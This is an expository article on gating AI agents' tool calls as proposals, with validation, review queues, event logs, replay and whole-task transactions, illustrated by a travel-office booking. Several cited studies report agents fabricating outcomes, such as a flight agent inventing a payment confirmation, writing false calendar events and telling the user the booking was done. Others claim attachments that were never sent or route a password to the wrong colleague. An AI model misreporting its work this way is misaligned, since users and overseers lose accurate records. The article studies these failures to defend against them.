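# Separating model proposals from committed state: validation gates, review queues and rollback in agentic tool use

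## What separating proposals from committed state means

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the model's tool calls. These calls can read a database, edit a file, book a room or send a message, so the model's output can change things that other people rely on. A system's committed state is the set of records that the system and its users treat as true, such as a travel office's bookings or the main copy of a company's code.

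One way to limit the harm from a mistaken agent is to treat every change it requests to committed state as a proposal, which takes effect only after passing one or more checks, called gates. The commit is the step that makes the proposal part of committed state or releases its effects on the outside world.

The running example is an invented travel office whose staff and agent edit the same bookings. The office's software adds one to a booking's version number with every committed change, and booking 17 is at version 5. It has a budget of 1,200, a flight at 500 and a hotel at 600. A staff member asks the agent to change the hotel and email the traveller about it. If model output took effect directly, the booking would change and the email would be sent as soon as the model produced the two requests, whatever the new hotel cost and even if someone else was editing the booking. If the requests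 are only proposals, the software can first look up the new hotel, compare the total with the budget and confirm that booking 17 is still at version 5.

### The tool-call cycle

A language model produces text and cannot change a booking by itself. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how a model uses tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured block containing the tool's name and arguments. The developer's program, called the host, reads the block, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another request. The model receives the tool's schema and results but not its code.

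For booking 17, the model might emit a request to run a "change hotel" action with the booking number, the version it read and an identifier for the new hotel. The booking has not changed yet. The host holds data describing a change, which it can run, refuse, queue or show to a person. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running agents' tool calls as transactions, describes the tool call as the point where model text becomes a system action. Many existing safeguards are placed at the tool call for that reason, including lists of allowed tools and prompts that ask a person for permission.

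Hosts don't have to use this opening, and the simplest ones run every request immediately. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a widely used standard that connects models to tools, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It does require the servers that provide the tools to validate all inputs.

A gate in the host covers only the calls that pass through the host. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these have usually finished before the developer's program receives the response. Chang and Geng (2026) state the general condition in *Mnemosyne*, another transaction system for agents. Their safety proofs assume that no component can write to the committed record except through the gate. An agent breaks this assumption if it has the password to the bookings database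 as well as a well-guarded "change hotel" action.

### Why model output, user claims and tool results all start as proposals

A schema check can catch a missing argument or a word where a number belongs, but not a well-formed request that makes no sense. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for fabricated actions by agents, sorts such actions by what they contradict: the task's instructions, the history of the interaction, or what the environment currently shows. In one case, an agent had to notify two colleagues about invalid passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click was malformed and the screen stayed on Mike's conversation. The agent carried on as if the navigation had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. A schema check would not have caught this error, because the message was well formed and went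 to a real person through a working tool.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean AI Safety Institutes, documents a longer chain of errors. An agent had to book a flight through a web browser and then copy the confirmed flights into a calendar. It clicked the "Pay" button. The tool's reply included an instruction to take a new snapshot of the page to see any changes, but the agent only waited, then reported a dialog confirming the payment. No tool output contained that dialog, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked another element, again took no snapshot, and reported that it could see the reservation details page. Without having read that page, it created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed",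 then told the user that the booking was complete.

The first false report changed no records. The error spread when the agent's own text became the source for calendar entries. A gate in front of the calendar could have held those entries until a tool returned a reservation number. *Agents Need Transaction Boundaries, Not Bigger Prompts*, a practitioner's blog post, also recommends reading the state again after every change to confirm that the change happened. That check would have helped earlier in the chain.

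The researchers chose this single run as an illustration, and flight booking was the only scenario in which any agent showed explicit awareness of being in a simulation. The run is good evidence of how the failure unfolds, but not of how often it happens. Related failures also occurred in ordinary office tasks in the same evaluation. Some agents emailed guessed addresses instead of looking up the real one in the database, and the same wrong address appeared six times. Another agent wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, although its tool call included no attachment.

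A user's statement about the records is still a claim, even though the agent's purpose is to do what users want. In a refund scenario from the same evaluation, the agent had to authenticate a customer against the company's database. The customer supplied a phone number, but the database had none on file, so the agent relied on the email and billing addresses, which did match. Likewise, a traveller who writes that the budget for booking 17 is now 1,500 has proposed a change to the budget. The budget stays at 1,200 until someone with the authority to approve the change does so.

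Tool results are usually more reliable, but Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give several reasons why they can still mislead. Copies of a database lag behind the original, and other people change a record after the agent has read it. A request can also time out after the write has gone through, so an agent that takes the error to mean the write failed and repeats the call may book the room twice. The Model Context Protocol page recommends that the client, the host's side of the connection, validate tool results before passing them to the model. It also requires clients to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server.

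Chang and Geng state the principle as "a proposal is not truth". In their system, the verdict depends only on a proposal's content, not on who produced it, so a better model makes more useful proposals but gains no extra power to write to committed state. An office can still have rules about who may approve what, and approval is then another fact to check. The gate protects only against hazards that its written rules cover, and no gate of this kind can establish that the digital records match the physical world.

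### What can happen to a proposal

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies database ideas to agents. It defines an agent's work as ready to commit only if the work meets the task's conditions and preserves every invariant, meaning every condition that must hold in committed state after each change. Otherwise the system reverses or offsets the work. In daily use, a system needs more options than committing work or cancelling its effects.

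Suppose the agent picks a hotel at 650. The total with the flight is 1,150 and the booking is still at version 5, so the proposal commits. Booking 17 moves to version 6 and the email goes out.

If the agent picks a hotel at 750, the total comes to 1,250 and the host returns the proposal for revision. The host should include the reason. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes malformed requests and unknown tools, which models are less likely to be able to fix, from errors such as a departure date in the past, which clients should pass on so that the model can correct itself and retry. Given "over budget by 50", the model can work out how much to cut, but after a bare refusal it would have to guess. If no acceptable revision comes back, committed state does not change.

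A deferral records the reason for the delay and leaves the proposal undecided until the missing information or a reviewer is available. For example, the hotel may not have confirmed its price, or the office may want a manager to approve any change made within two days of travel. The protocol supports a limited form of deferral, in which a server can answer a tool call with a request for missing input and the client sends the call again once it has the answer.

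A capability gap is a legitimate request that the available actions cannot express or the available checks cannot judge. For example, a traveller might want the hotel bill split between two departments when the software has no action for splitting a bill. The agent may force the request into the nearest existing action or make something up. Zhang and colleagues found agents prone to fabrication in six settings, including when a goal looks reasonable but the environment cannot satisfy it, and when a question falls outside the task. In one case, an agent seeking a colleague's approval for some deletions was asked a question it had no information to answer, and replied "1-2 weeks". Logging the gap lets the agent stop without making something up and shows developers which action is missing.

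In the remaining case, somebody notices after the commit that the new hotel is in the wrong town, and the office has to undo a change that passed every check. Rollback restores the previous state. Where that is impossible, compensation offsets the original action with a new one, such as refunding a charge.

A gate that returned or deferred everything would never commit an error, but it would be useless because it would never commit a valid proposal either. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore scores gates on two rates: how often a gate commits a proposal when the current state no longer permits it, and how often it commits one when the state does permit it. A good gate keeps the first rate low and the second high.

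### Three classes of effect

The harm a wrong commit does depends on what the action does to the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents mid-task, starts by distinguishing an agent's context from its surroundings. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the outside world is only partly recoverable, to a degree that depends on the action. In *Atomix*, a third transaction system, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) divide effects in a way that suits the travel office.

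A reversible effect is one that a later action can undo. *Revisable by Design* defines this strictly, calling an action *a* reversible if some action *a*⁻¹ exists such that running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. Mohammadi and colleagues use a looser definition that includes actions that cost something to undo, such as a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee. Their system runs reversible actions immediately and cancels them if the task later fails. Outsiders see the effect in the meantime, so a hotel may record a reservation that the system cancels an hour later.

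A holdable effect is one that the system can keep internal until commit. The new hotel's entry in the office's own database is an example. The software can write the entry to a copy, apply it if the proposal passes, and otherwise discard it without anyone outside seeing it.

An irreversible effect is one that no later action can undo. Examples include sending an email, which a second email can apologise for but not unsend, and deleting a live database that has no backup. The system can often hold such an action back before it runs, but can't reverse it afterwards.

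The request for booking 17 therefore contains three effects, one of each class: a reservation with the new hotel, a change to the office's record, and an email. Given these classes, the system should send the email last, once the hotel change is settled. All of this depends on each tool being classified correctly, which Mohammadi and colleagues list among the assumptions behind their guarantees. If a developer marks the email tool as reversible, the system will send the email at once and later try to cancel it.

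### Where the idea comes from

Most of these ideas are older than language models. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traces the database transaction to contract law, where parties negotiate and then bind themselves by an act such as signing. A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. Once it has committed, only further transactions can alter its effects. For example, if an employee was paid too little, the remedy is another payment. Gray also distinguishes the classes of effect, in slightly different form. The system must be able to undo "protected" actions, such as ordinary database writes. It cannot undo "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, so it records them and performs them only at commit. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing to scratch files, don't need to be undone.

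Gray's hard case is a travel agent. Each deal with an airline or hotel is a complete transaction that the agent cannot later cancel unilaterally. Gray proposed logging how to reverse each step, so that the agent could work back through the log if the customer called off the trip. Where no automatic reversal existed, the system might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

In the same year, Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, dealt with several users changing the same data. The usual method was to lock a record while one user worked on it. They let everyone work without locks on private copies, then checked each set of changes for conflicts with what others had committed in the meantime. Other users saw only the changes that passed, and a transaction that failed the check had to start again. The method works well when conflicts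 are rare. It gets harder when a transaction spends a long time between its first read and its final check, as is normal for an agent that may take minutes to finish a task. Kung and Robinson also treated returning an answer to a query as a write that needed the same validation, a rule that fits agents closely. By that standard, the flight-booking agent's final message to its user needed a check as much as its calendar events did.

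Programmers know the pattern from pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes them as a way to propose merging changes from one branch of a project into another, so that collaborators can review the work before the merge. The gate here includes a person who reads the change and may ask for a different one.

Databases were mostly designed on the assumption that whoever wrote a request could be trusted. Chang and Geng argue that agents break this assumption, and illustrate it with a family's Thanksgiving. The father's flight is late, so an agent replans the afternoon's drives. The new schedule is well formed, but it reuses an off-peak driving time for a trip that now falls in rush hour, and it silently drops the grandmother's pickup. A conventional transaction system would store the plan with both faults. Chang and Geng's system rejects the impossible drive because the travel time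 breaks a declared rule, and rejects the missing pickup because a committed obligation may not simply disappear.

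## Giving people and models the same actions, and logging them

A gate can check a proposed action only if the host has a description of what the action would do, and the argument list in a tool's schema is not enough. To enforce a budget, the host also needs a specification of which records the action reads and writes, whether anything can undo its effects, and who may request it.

### Defining an action

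In the travel office, a full definition of "change hotel" could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | change_hotel |
| Arguments | booking (a booking number); expected_version (a whole number); new_hotel (an identifier from the hotel list) |
| Reads | the booking's version, budget and flight price; the new hotel's current price |
| Writes | a reservation at the new hotel; the hotel and version number in the office's record |
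| Effect class | reservation: reversible, possibly for a fee; office record: holdable |
| Who may request it | staff and the agent |
| Handler | one function that runs the checks and makes the change |

For booking 17, the agent would send `change_hotel(booking=17, expected_version=5, new_hotel="H208")`.

The arguments leave out the price because a model could make up a low one that would pass the budget check. They include only an identifier, so the handler has to look up the price itself.

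Emailing the traveller is defined as a separate action. If "change hotel" also sent the email, the whole action would become irreversible, and the office could not hold the email back until the hotel was settled.

The effect class tells the host when to run an action, but anyone who later works from the log needs to know whether running it again would do damage. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, labels actions for this purpose. A pure action touches nothing outside the program. An idempotent action has the same effect on the world whether it runs once or twice, like writing H208 into the same record. A compensatable action has a separate action that offsets it, and a one-shot action has none. An action labeled "unknown" blocks any claim that the outside world is back where it was. Nakajima notes separately whether the log holds the action's result. For instance, the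 money spent on a language model call can't be recovered, but a program can reread the stored reply for free.

### One handler for the screen and the model

Staff change hotels through a form, while the agent uses a tool call. If developers write separate code for each, the two tend to become inconsistent, for example when someone adds a budget check to the form but forgets to add it to the tool. A shared action interface sends form submissions and tool calls to the same handler, so both go through the same checks.

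Browser makers are trying this arrangement on websites. Under WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, a page registers some of its own functions as tools that an agent in the browser can call. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft, which is not a web standard, describes people and agents working in the same page through the application's existing logic. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers a public trial from Chrome 149, but warns that a complex site will probably have to restructure its code and that an agent can't tell which tools a site has until it visits.

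*The Story Behind MCP-Web*, a developer's blog post about a library for such pages, makes parity the design principle, meaning that the model should be able to do whatever the person can, and the reverse. The person uses a mouse and the model uses tools, but both change the same on-screen state. The developer accepts that the app has to be open in a browser and that the design limits uses involving several people at once. The travel office has several people editing the same bookings, so its shared handler would have to run on the server.

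A developer can also start with the tools and generate the screen from them. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents in simulated apps, automatically generates a view for each new app where people can browse the app's contents and use its tools.

### From intention to event log

Once the actions are defined, the host can keep an event log, an append-only record of proposals, decisions and changes. In event sourcing, an older software pattern, the log is the primary record and the program computes the current state from it. If S₀ is the starting state and e₁, e₂, … are the events in order, a function f computes each new state from the previous state and the next event: Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ). Replay means repeating this calculation from S₀.

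Part of the office's log for booking 17 might read as follows, with invented event numbers.

| Event | Entry | Booking 17 after this event |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Agent proposes a hotel at 750 | version 5, hotel at 600 |
| 102 | Host returns the proposal: over budget by 50 | version 5, hotel at 600 |
| 103 | Agent proposes a hotel at 650 | version 5, hotel at 600 |
| 104 | Host accepts the proposal and changes the hotel | version 6, hotel at 650 |

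Only event 104 changes the booking. The others still belong in the log, because without them nobody could tell that the agent's first choice broke the budget.

Dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applies event sourcing to agents that write software. The name stands for Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents, and the design works in six steps:

1. The agent emits an intention, a structured text object that either proposes changes to files or reports a problem. It identifies the task and the attempt, and it carries a key for spotting duplicates. The agent itself cannot write to the project or to the log.
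2. A fixed program, the orchestrator, checks the object against a schema and against a contract that sets out what each type of task may do. The schema accepts changes to files in only two folders.
3. If the object fails, the orchestrator records a rejection.
4. If it passes, the orchestrator writes the files and appends the matching events to the log.
5. The orchestrator recomputes the project's task list from the log.
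6. To verify the result, it replays the log from the first event, writes out the task list in a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. It then compares this hash with the stored one.

The paper is inconsistent about the order within step 4. Its stated principle is to record an event before any irreversible effect, but its pipeline description puts the file write before the log entry. If the program crashes after writing the file but before logging the event, the log has no record of the change. Logging first avoids this, because when the program restarts it can find any logged change that was never made and complete it.

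The hash covers the task list, the project details and some indexes, but not the contents of the code files. If someone edits a source file by hand, the hashes still match and verification passes. In the travel office, the same check would confirm that the bookings table agrees with the log, but not that the hotel is holding a room.

Dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects. The first, a landing page, had 9 tasks and produced 49 events. The second, a clinic dashboard, had 50 tasks and four agents, each running a different model, and produced 86 events over about 15 hours. At the time of analysis, 31 of the 50 tasks were done. Both logs passed the replay check, and neither project had any rejections.

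The paper takes the absence of rejections as a sign that the strict output format made the agents comply. It also means that step 3, which protects the project from a bad proposal, never ran. In the landing-page project, AI coding tools simulated the orchestrator's behaviour, so that run is weak evidence of how a fixed program would perform. The dashboard project cut the event vocabulary from fifteen types to five, and none of the five records a rejection or a file write. The paper argues that readers can infer the omitted events from the sequence of claimed and completed tasks, but while they can infer that a write took place, they can't infer what it contained. The completion events carry acceptance results such as "Rules documented: true", entered under the name of the agent that did the task. Agents can record things that aren't true, as with the calendar entries for a flight that nobody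 had booked, so these results are weak evidence that the work was done properly.

Dos Santos Filho claims only technical feasibility, which is about what the evidence supports. Two projects showed that agents can work through such a log and that the task list can be rebuilt from it. We still don't know how many bad changes the gate would stop.

### People and agents under the same rules

ESAA's schema requires the submitter of an intention to have a name that begins with "agent", so people do not use that entry point. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) has staff, scripts and agents all submit proposals in the same form, and treats all of them as untrusted.

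A policy engine compares each proposal with the current state and with written rules, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. For an approved proposal, the system creates a contract that names the permitted action, the resource and a time limit. It then issues a short-lived credential that works only within those terms. An agent with a credential to shut down one server can't use it on another, even if its reasoning goes wrong after the approval.

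OpenKedge's log uses hashes to link the proposal, the facts the engine consulted, the decision, the contract and the outcome, so that later tampering is detectable. An auditor can confirm from ESAA's log that a change was accepted, and can also look up in OpenKedge's log which facts and rules led to the acceptance.

Chang and Geng's gate gives the same result whoever made the proposal, but OpenKedge takes the proposer into account. One rule in its test system stops an agent from changing a business's opening status if a human operator changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The trust score is a running measure of the agent's past performance. When two proposals conflict, the system ranks them by a weighted sum of the proposers' authority and trust. This makes the outcome predictable but not always correct, because a manager who enters the wrong opening hours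 outranks an agent that has the right ones.

He and Yu tested the system in simulation. When a person proposed "open" and an agent proposed "closed" at the same time, the person's proposal won. The engine also blocked an agent from deleting a server that other services depended on, and from shrinking a cluster of servers during peak traffic. Submitting the same 10,000 proposals again produced identical logs and states each time, and the policy check averaged 11 milliseconds. The paper gives no rate of wrongly blocked or wrongly approved proposals, so the tests show only that particular rules work. He and Yu acknowledge that people have to foresee the danger and write those rules by hand. The engine blocked the server deletion because it had a rule about dependencies and could look them up.

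### What replay and forking can restore

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent system that uses its log to replay and fork past runs. The log stores every model reply and tool result, so replay can reuse them without making new calls. A user can also fork a run by copying the log up to some event and continuing differently from there. A fork at step 150 of a 200-step run needs new calls only for the steps after the fork.

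The worked example is a research task on three companies for an investor. It produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Every call returned a prerecorded reply, and two runs gave identical logs. A reader can trace each claim in the final memos to the model request that produced it and the document behind it. This helps with checking a claim but doesn't show that the claim is true, since false claims can be traced just as easily.

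Three months later, Nakajima published a second paper that narrows these promises. It distinguishes seven meanings of "replay", ranging from reproducing the same bytes, through rebuilding the same state, to the outside world matching what the log describes. A system can provide some of these without the others. Rebuilding state is the easy one, because applying a fixed rule to a fixed list of events always gives the same result. Running the agent live again may give a different result if two parts of the program react to the same event and write to the same field, because the final value can depend on which goes first.

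Nakajima then took 5,540 public logs from the first paper's system and considered every possible cut, where a cut keeps the earlier events and discards the later ones. The table shows how many of these cuts would be safe for each use.

| Use of the log after the cut | Safe | Safe on conditions | Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rebuild the recorded state | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue the run from the cut | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
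| Treat the discarded events as if they never happened | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

The 36,251 points where continuing a run is unsafe all fall between a request to a model and the model's reply. The log doesn't show whether the call went through, so continuing from there may duplicate the call or lose it. At the conditional points, the program must reuse the stored reply instead of calling the model again. The 160,076 safe points all come before the run's first outside request, so they are the easiest cases.

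The bottom row matters most for the travel office. If the office forks booking 17's history just before the email was sent and picks another hotel, the new log won't contain the email, even though the traveller has already read it.

The paper also examined 121 forks that users of the system had made. In every fork, the copied events matched their originals, but none of the copied histories included an outside request. Only a purpose-built test, with a stand-in for the model, included one, and it reused the stored reply correctly. These counts come from one family of software and include only model calls as outside effects. An office that also sends emails and charges cards would have to handle more kinds of event.

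### The argument that shared actions help oversight

Supporters of a shared interface expect it to make agents easier to supervise, most directly because people can read and repeat what the agent did. "Change hotel, booking 17, version 5, H208" describes a task staff do every day. A supervisor who doubts the choice can enter the same values in the form and see what the checks return. An agent that works by clicking around a screen may leave only screenshots and coordinates. In *ARE*, a developer can return to an earlier step, edit the tool call and run the scenario again. That is harmless in a simulation, but in a live office it is subject to the limits that Nakajima found.

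Using one handler for both staff and the agent also keeps the rules consistent. If staff can save an over-budget booking through the form, the budget isn't an invariant, even if the agent's tool enforces it. The agent may then open a booking that already breaks a rule, and the gate will reject every small correction it tries to make.

Finally, sharing actions makes human and model records easier to compare. The office can count how often its checks send back proposals from staff and from the agent, and why. It would still have to account for staff getting the harder bookings.

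A direct test would have people supervise the same agent through shared actions and through separate ones. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026), a workshop poster on agent interfaces, proposes a similar test in which people would oversee the same task through either a readable text stream or an opaque replay of a graphical screen. Most existing experiments test the narrower claim that a better display helps people understand an agent's record.

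In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave eight people records of agents at work and asked them 14 or 15 questions about each, such as where the time went and which files the agent had produced. Each person used a new display for one record and an existing dashboard for another, and both offered the same kinds of information. Answers took 90 seconds on average with the new display and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time. Accuracy was 93% with the new display and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. In a smaller trial in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people using a visual display answered 21 of 25 questions correctly, on tasks that may have favoured visual search.

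Noticing an error is harder than looking up a fact. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people find errors in the work of an agent that operates a web browser, in three experiments with twelve people each. The final design explicitly listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed, with a difference of 0.18. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right with this design than with the older display.

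With twelve people, those estimates are rough, but the pattern is still worrying for anyone relying on a clear log, because a tidy record can persuade reviewers as easily as it informs them. In an earlier experiment in the same series, a participant asked the agent to order food and believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, when the cart held only two. A shared handler could prevent that mistake by reading the cart after the change and logging what it finds, but it wouldn't help when a log entry accurately records a bad decision.

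The amount of material is another obstacle. In a study of research agents, *Atlas* (2026) reports an average of 170 files and other items per run, in runs of about 84 minutes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. The consistency argument therefore looks stronger than the argument from readable logs, because a budget check in the handler applies to every proposal, including the many that nobody reads.

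### The same actions can produce different behaviour

The form in which a shared action reaches the model matters. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) compared two common forms. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers named tools with structured arguments, while a command line takes a line of text. Shi and colleagues generated both from one definition of each action and sent the decoded requests through the same checks and execution code. The two differed only in how actions were presented, how requests were written and how feedback was worded.

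Six models worked in three simulated environments: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and science tasks in ScienceWorld. Each cell gives the score with the command line, then with MCP.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
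| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

The command line scored higher in ten of the eighteen pairs and MCP in eight, so neither is better in general. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, scoring 36.6 points lower with MCP on household chores, but it scored 4.9 points higher with MCP on shopping. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model on household chores and science tasks, never had a gap of more than four points between the two interfaces. The gaps may be smaller still for today's leading models, which the study did not include.

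Shi and colleagues also compared 2,004 matched pairs of runs and found that 94.3% diverged at some step in the action chosen, the type of failure, the outcome or the recovery. Taken alone, that figure overstates the interface's influence, since a model can behave differently on two attempts at the same task. A test that held the situation fixed and changed one part of the interface at a time provides better evidence. For Qwen3-32B on household chores, changing only how requests were written changed the rate of failed requests by 84.4 percentage points.

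A fairly simple repair helps with errors of this kind. The model first chooses an action and its arguments, and the host checks them. If the model then writes the request badly, the host has it correct the wording without changing the choice. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores by between 0.8 and 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. In the travel office, a misplaced bracket would no longer lead the agent to pick a different hotel.

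The study did not involve people, so it can't show which interface makes supervision easier, but it complicates comparisons between human and model records. If the agent chooses over-budget hotels more often than staff do, the cause might be the agent's judgement, or it might be that the staff's form shows the remaining budget and the agent's tool description doesn't.

### Objections to the shared interface

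A log of actions records what happened but often leaves out why. The entry for booking 17 shows that the agent chose H208, but the request was only to change the hotel. The agent may have chosen H208 because it was cheaper or nearer the traveller's meeting. The office could make "reason" a required argument. A model can write a plausible reason for a poor choice, so the reason is only a claim, but a reviewer can check a claim like "nearer the meeting" on a map.

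For larger projects, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose recording the interpretation of a request before work starts. Their example is a request to make some slow software tools "asynchronous without breaking existing assistants". Three coding agents interpret this differently, and each one's code passes its own tests, but the pieces don't work together. Under their proposal, Agentic Consensus, the project keeps a versioned record of what its members have agreed, linked to the code and to the evidence for each point. An agent proposes a change to a particular version of that record, and a person selects the intended interpretation. The log then keeps that interpretation, the rejected alternatives and the name of the person who chose.

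Ten experienced developers and researchers tried a working version for three days and said they understood agents' changes faster and more clearly. A controlled comparison couldn't confirm that decisions improved, because the cases were too easy to show a difference between review formats. Participants scored 18 out of 20 with plain source extracts and 20 out of 20 with each of the two formats that were more organised. Both lost points came from how one person read a label, and nobody approved an unsafe change in any format.

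Tightly defined actions may also push work to places where the log records less about it. If an agent is asked to split a hotel bill and the office has no action for that, it might use a shell, a program that runs almost any command, to run a script that edits the database directly. The log would then contain a line of code with no declared reads, writes or effect class. The office can keep the shell for calculations but withhold the database password from it, so that changes still have to go through the defined actions. Developers can also add the missing action, which gives agents less reason to work around the defined ones.

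Whether narrow actions make agents less capable depends on the design. In one study De Masi cites, agents fixing software succeeded 10.7 percentage points more often with a purpose-built text interface than with an ordinary Linux shell. In another, agents that acted by writing Python code had success rates up to 20% higher than agents that filled in structured calls. Both studies measured task completion, not how often agents evaded controls. Shi and colleagues' command line accepted only registered commands, so their results don't settle the question either.

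De Masi observes that raw programming interfaces are text, which models handle well, but that they are opaque to human overseers. A manager learns almost nothing from seeing `new_hotel="H208"`. The manager and the model can still share the same action, because the host can look up H208 and show the manager the hotel's name, the old and new totals and the budget, while the model continues to receive identifiers. The display should draw on the same records that the handler reads, because a manager shown a summary written by the agent would be in the same position as the participant who trusted the cart log.

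People and models can share actions but have different permissions. OpenKedge's one-hour rule restricts agents on an action that people may also request. In the Model Context Protocol's extension for on-screen apps, a tool is available to both the model and the screen by default, but a developer can reserve it for the screen. The protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* gives the example of a button that changes the quantity of an item in a shopping cart. In WebMCP, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the browser can let an agent fill in a form and leave the final click to the person, unless the developer has switched on automatic submission. The travel office could also set different permissions for "change budget". A manager's request to raise booking 17's budget to 1,500 would commit once it passed the checks, while the same request from the agent would wait for a manager's approval.

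## Holding changes back until the whole task can be checked

Whether a change passes a gate can depend on how much of the task the gate checks at once. Suppose the traveller on booking 17 wants a better flight and will accept a cheaper hotel to pay for it. The agent proposes a flight at 700, then a hotel at 450. The finished booking would cost 1,150, within the budget of 1,200, but with the new flight and the original hotel it would cost 1,300. A gate that checks each call separately rejects the flight unless the agent changes the hotel first, whereas one that waits for both calls accepts them.

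A system's unit of commitment is the amount of work it commits or rejects together, which can be one call, one phase of work or a whole task.

### One call, one phase or a whole task

A single call is the simplest unit to check. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* says administrators of the code-hosting platform can set each agent tool to run without asking, to run only after the user approves, or not to run at all. The agent sees the real result of each permitted call immediately, and no changes go out of date in a queue. Checking each call separately works well when the calls have little to do with each other.

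Checking each call separately works badly when calls that are harmless on their own are harmful in combination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that each have their own purchasing allowance. Each can buy an item within its allowance, even though the task permitted only one purchase in total. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe an agent that asks a database for a department's total travel expenses, then for the same total without one employee. The rules allow both queries, but subtracting one total from the other reveals what that employee spent.

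*Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that when an agent issues several calls in parallel, the others can go ahead while one waits for a person's approval. In the travel office, the email announcing the new hotel could go out while a manager is still considering the hotel.

When users must approve every call, they also have to confirm details they never specified. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance". The user would have to confirm the balance the bank returned and then the amount the agent calculated from it. Among the paper's test tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

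*Agentic Transaction* builds a data-analysis agent that works in repeated phases, each ending in a check. In each phase, the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. One of the checks uses a small language model to measure how much more probable the agent's code becomes given the evidence from the exploration. If the increase is very small, the code probably doesn't rest on that evidence, so the system drops the failed attempt from the agent's files and memory, and the agent tries again.

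On one of the six subject areas in KramaBench, a set of data-science tasks, the agent scored 90.0 with this isolation and 78.3 when failed attempts stayed in its files and memory. It also took more coding steps with isolation, an average of 25.5 compared with 20.1. The result is evidence that leftover errors spoil an agent's own later work, but the tasks involve no emails or bookings, so it does not show how well phases protect other people. If the office treated the hotel change and the email as separate phases, and a problem came up while the agent was writing the email, it would be too late to stop the hotel change.

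Holding back every change until the task is complete gives the gate the most information, but it also delays the changes the longest. In the meantime, a colleague may edit booking 17 or the hotel may sell the room.

### How Cordon holds back a task

Chen and colleagues use an example from computer operations to argue for checking the whole task. Someone asks an agent to diagnose an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key, a kind of password that programs use. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, since the diagnosis requires the logs, the commands are routine and the team expects a message. But the message draws on a summary of the logs, so it may reveal the key to people who aren't authorised to see it.

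Chen and colleagues state formally why a check on the message alone can't reliably catch this. Let π(H) be the part of a task's history H that the check can see. If a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ look the same to the check, so that π(H) = π(H′), it must either release the harmful message or block the harmless one. For example, a filter that searches messages for the key itself will miss a key that the summary has encoded or reworded.

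Their system, Cordon, delays the effects of tool calls so that the check can cover more of the task. It intercepts tool calls just before the host runs them and attaches each one to a transaction that covers the whole task. The transaction can span several model turns and retries. A new task, or a change in the agent's permissions, starts a new transaction.

Cordon writes the agent's file changes to a shadow copy. The agent's later reads come from that copy, so it can build on its own edits while everyone else still sees the original files. To run a command, Cordon copies the working folder into a temporary directory, adds the agent's earlier edits, and afterwards records which files the command created, changed or deleted, including changes that the command's text doesn't reveal.

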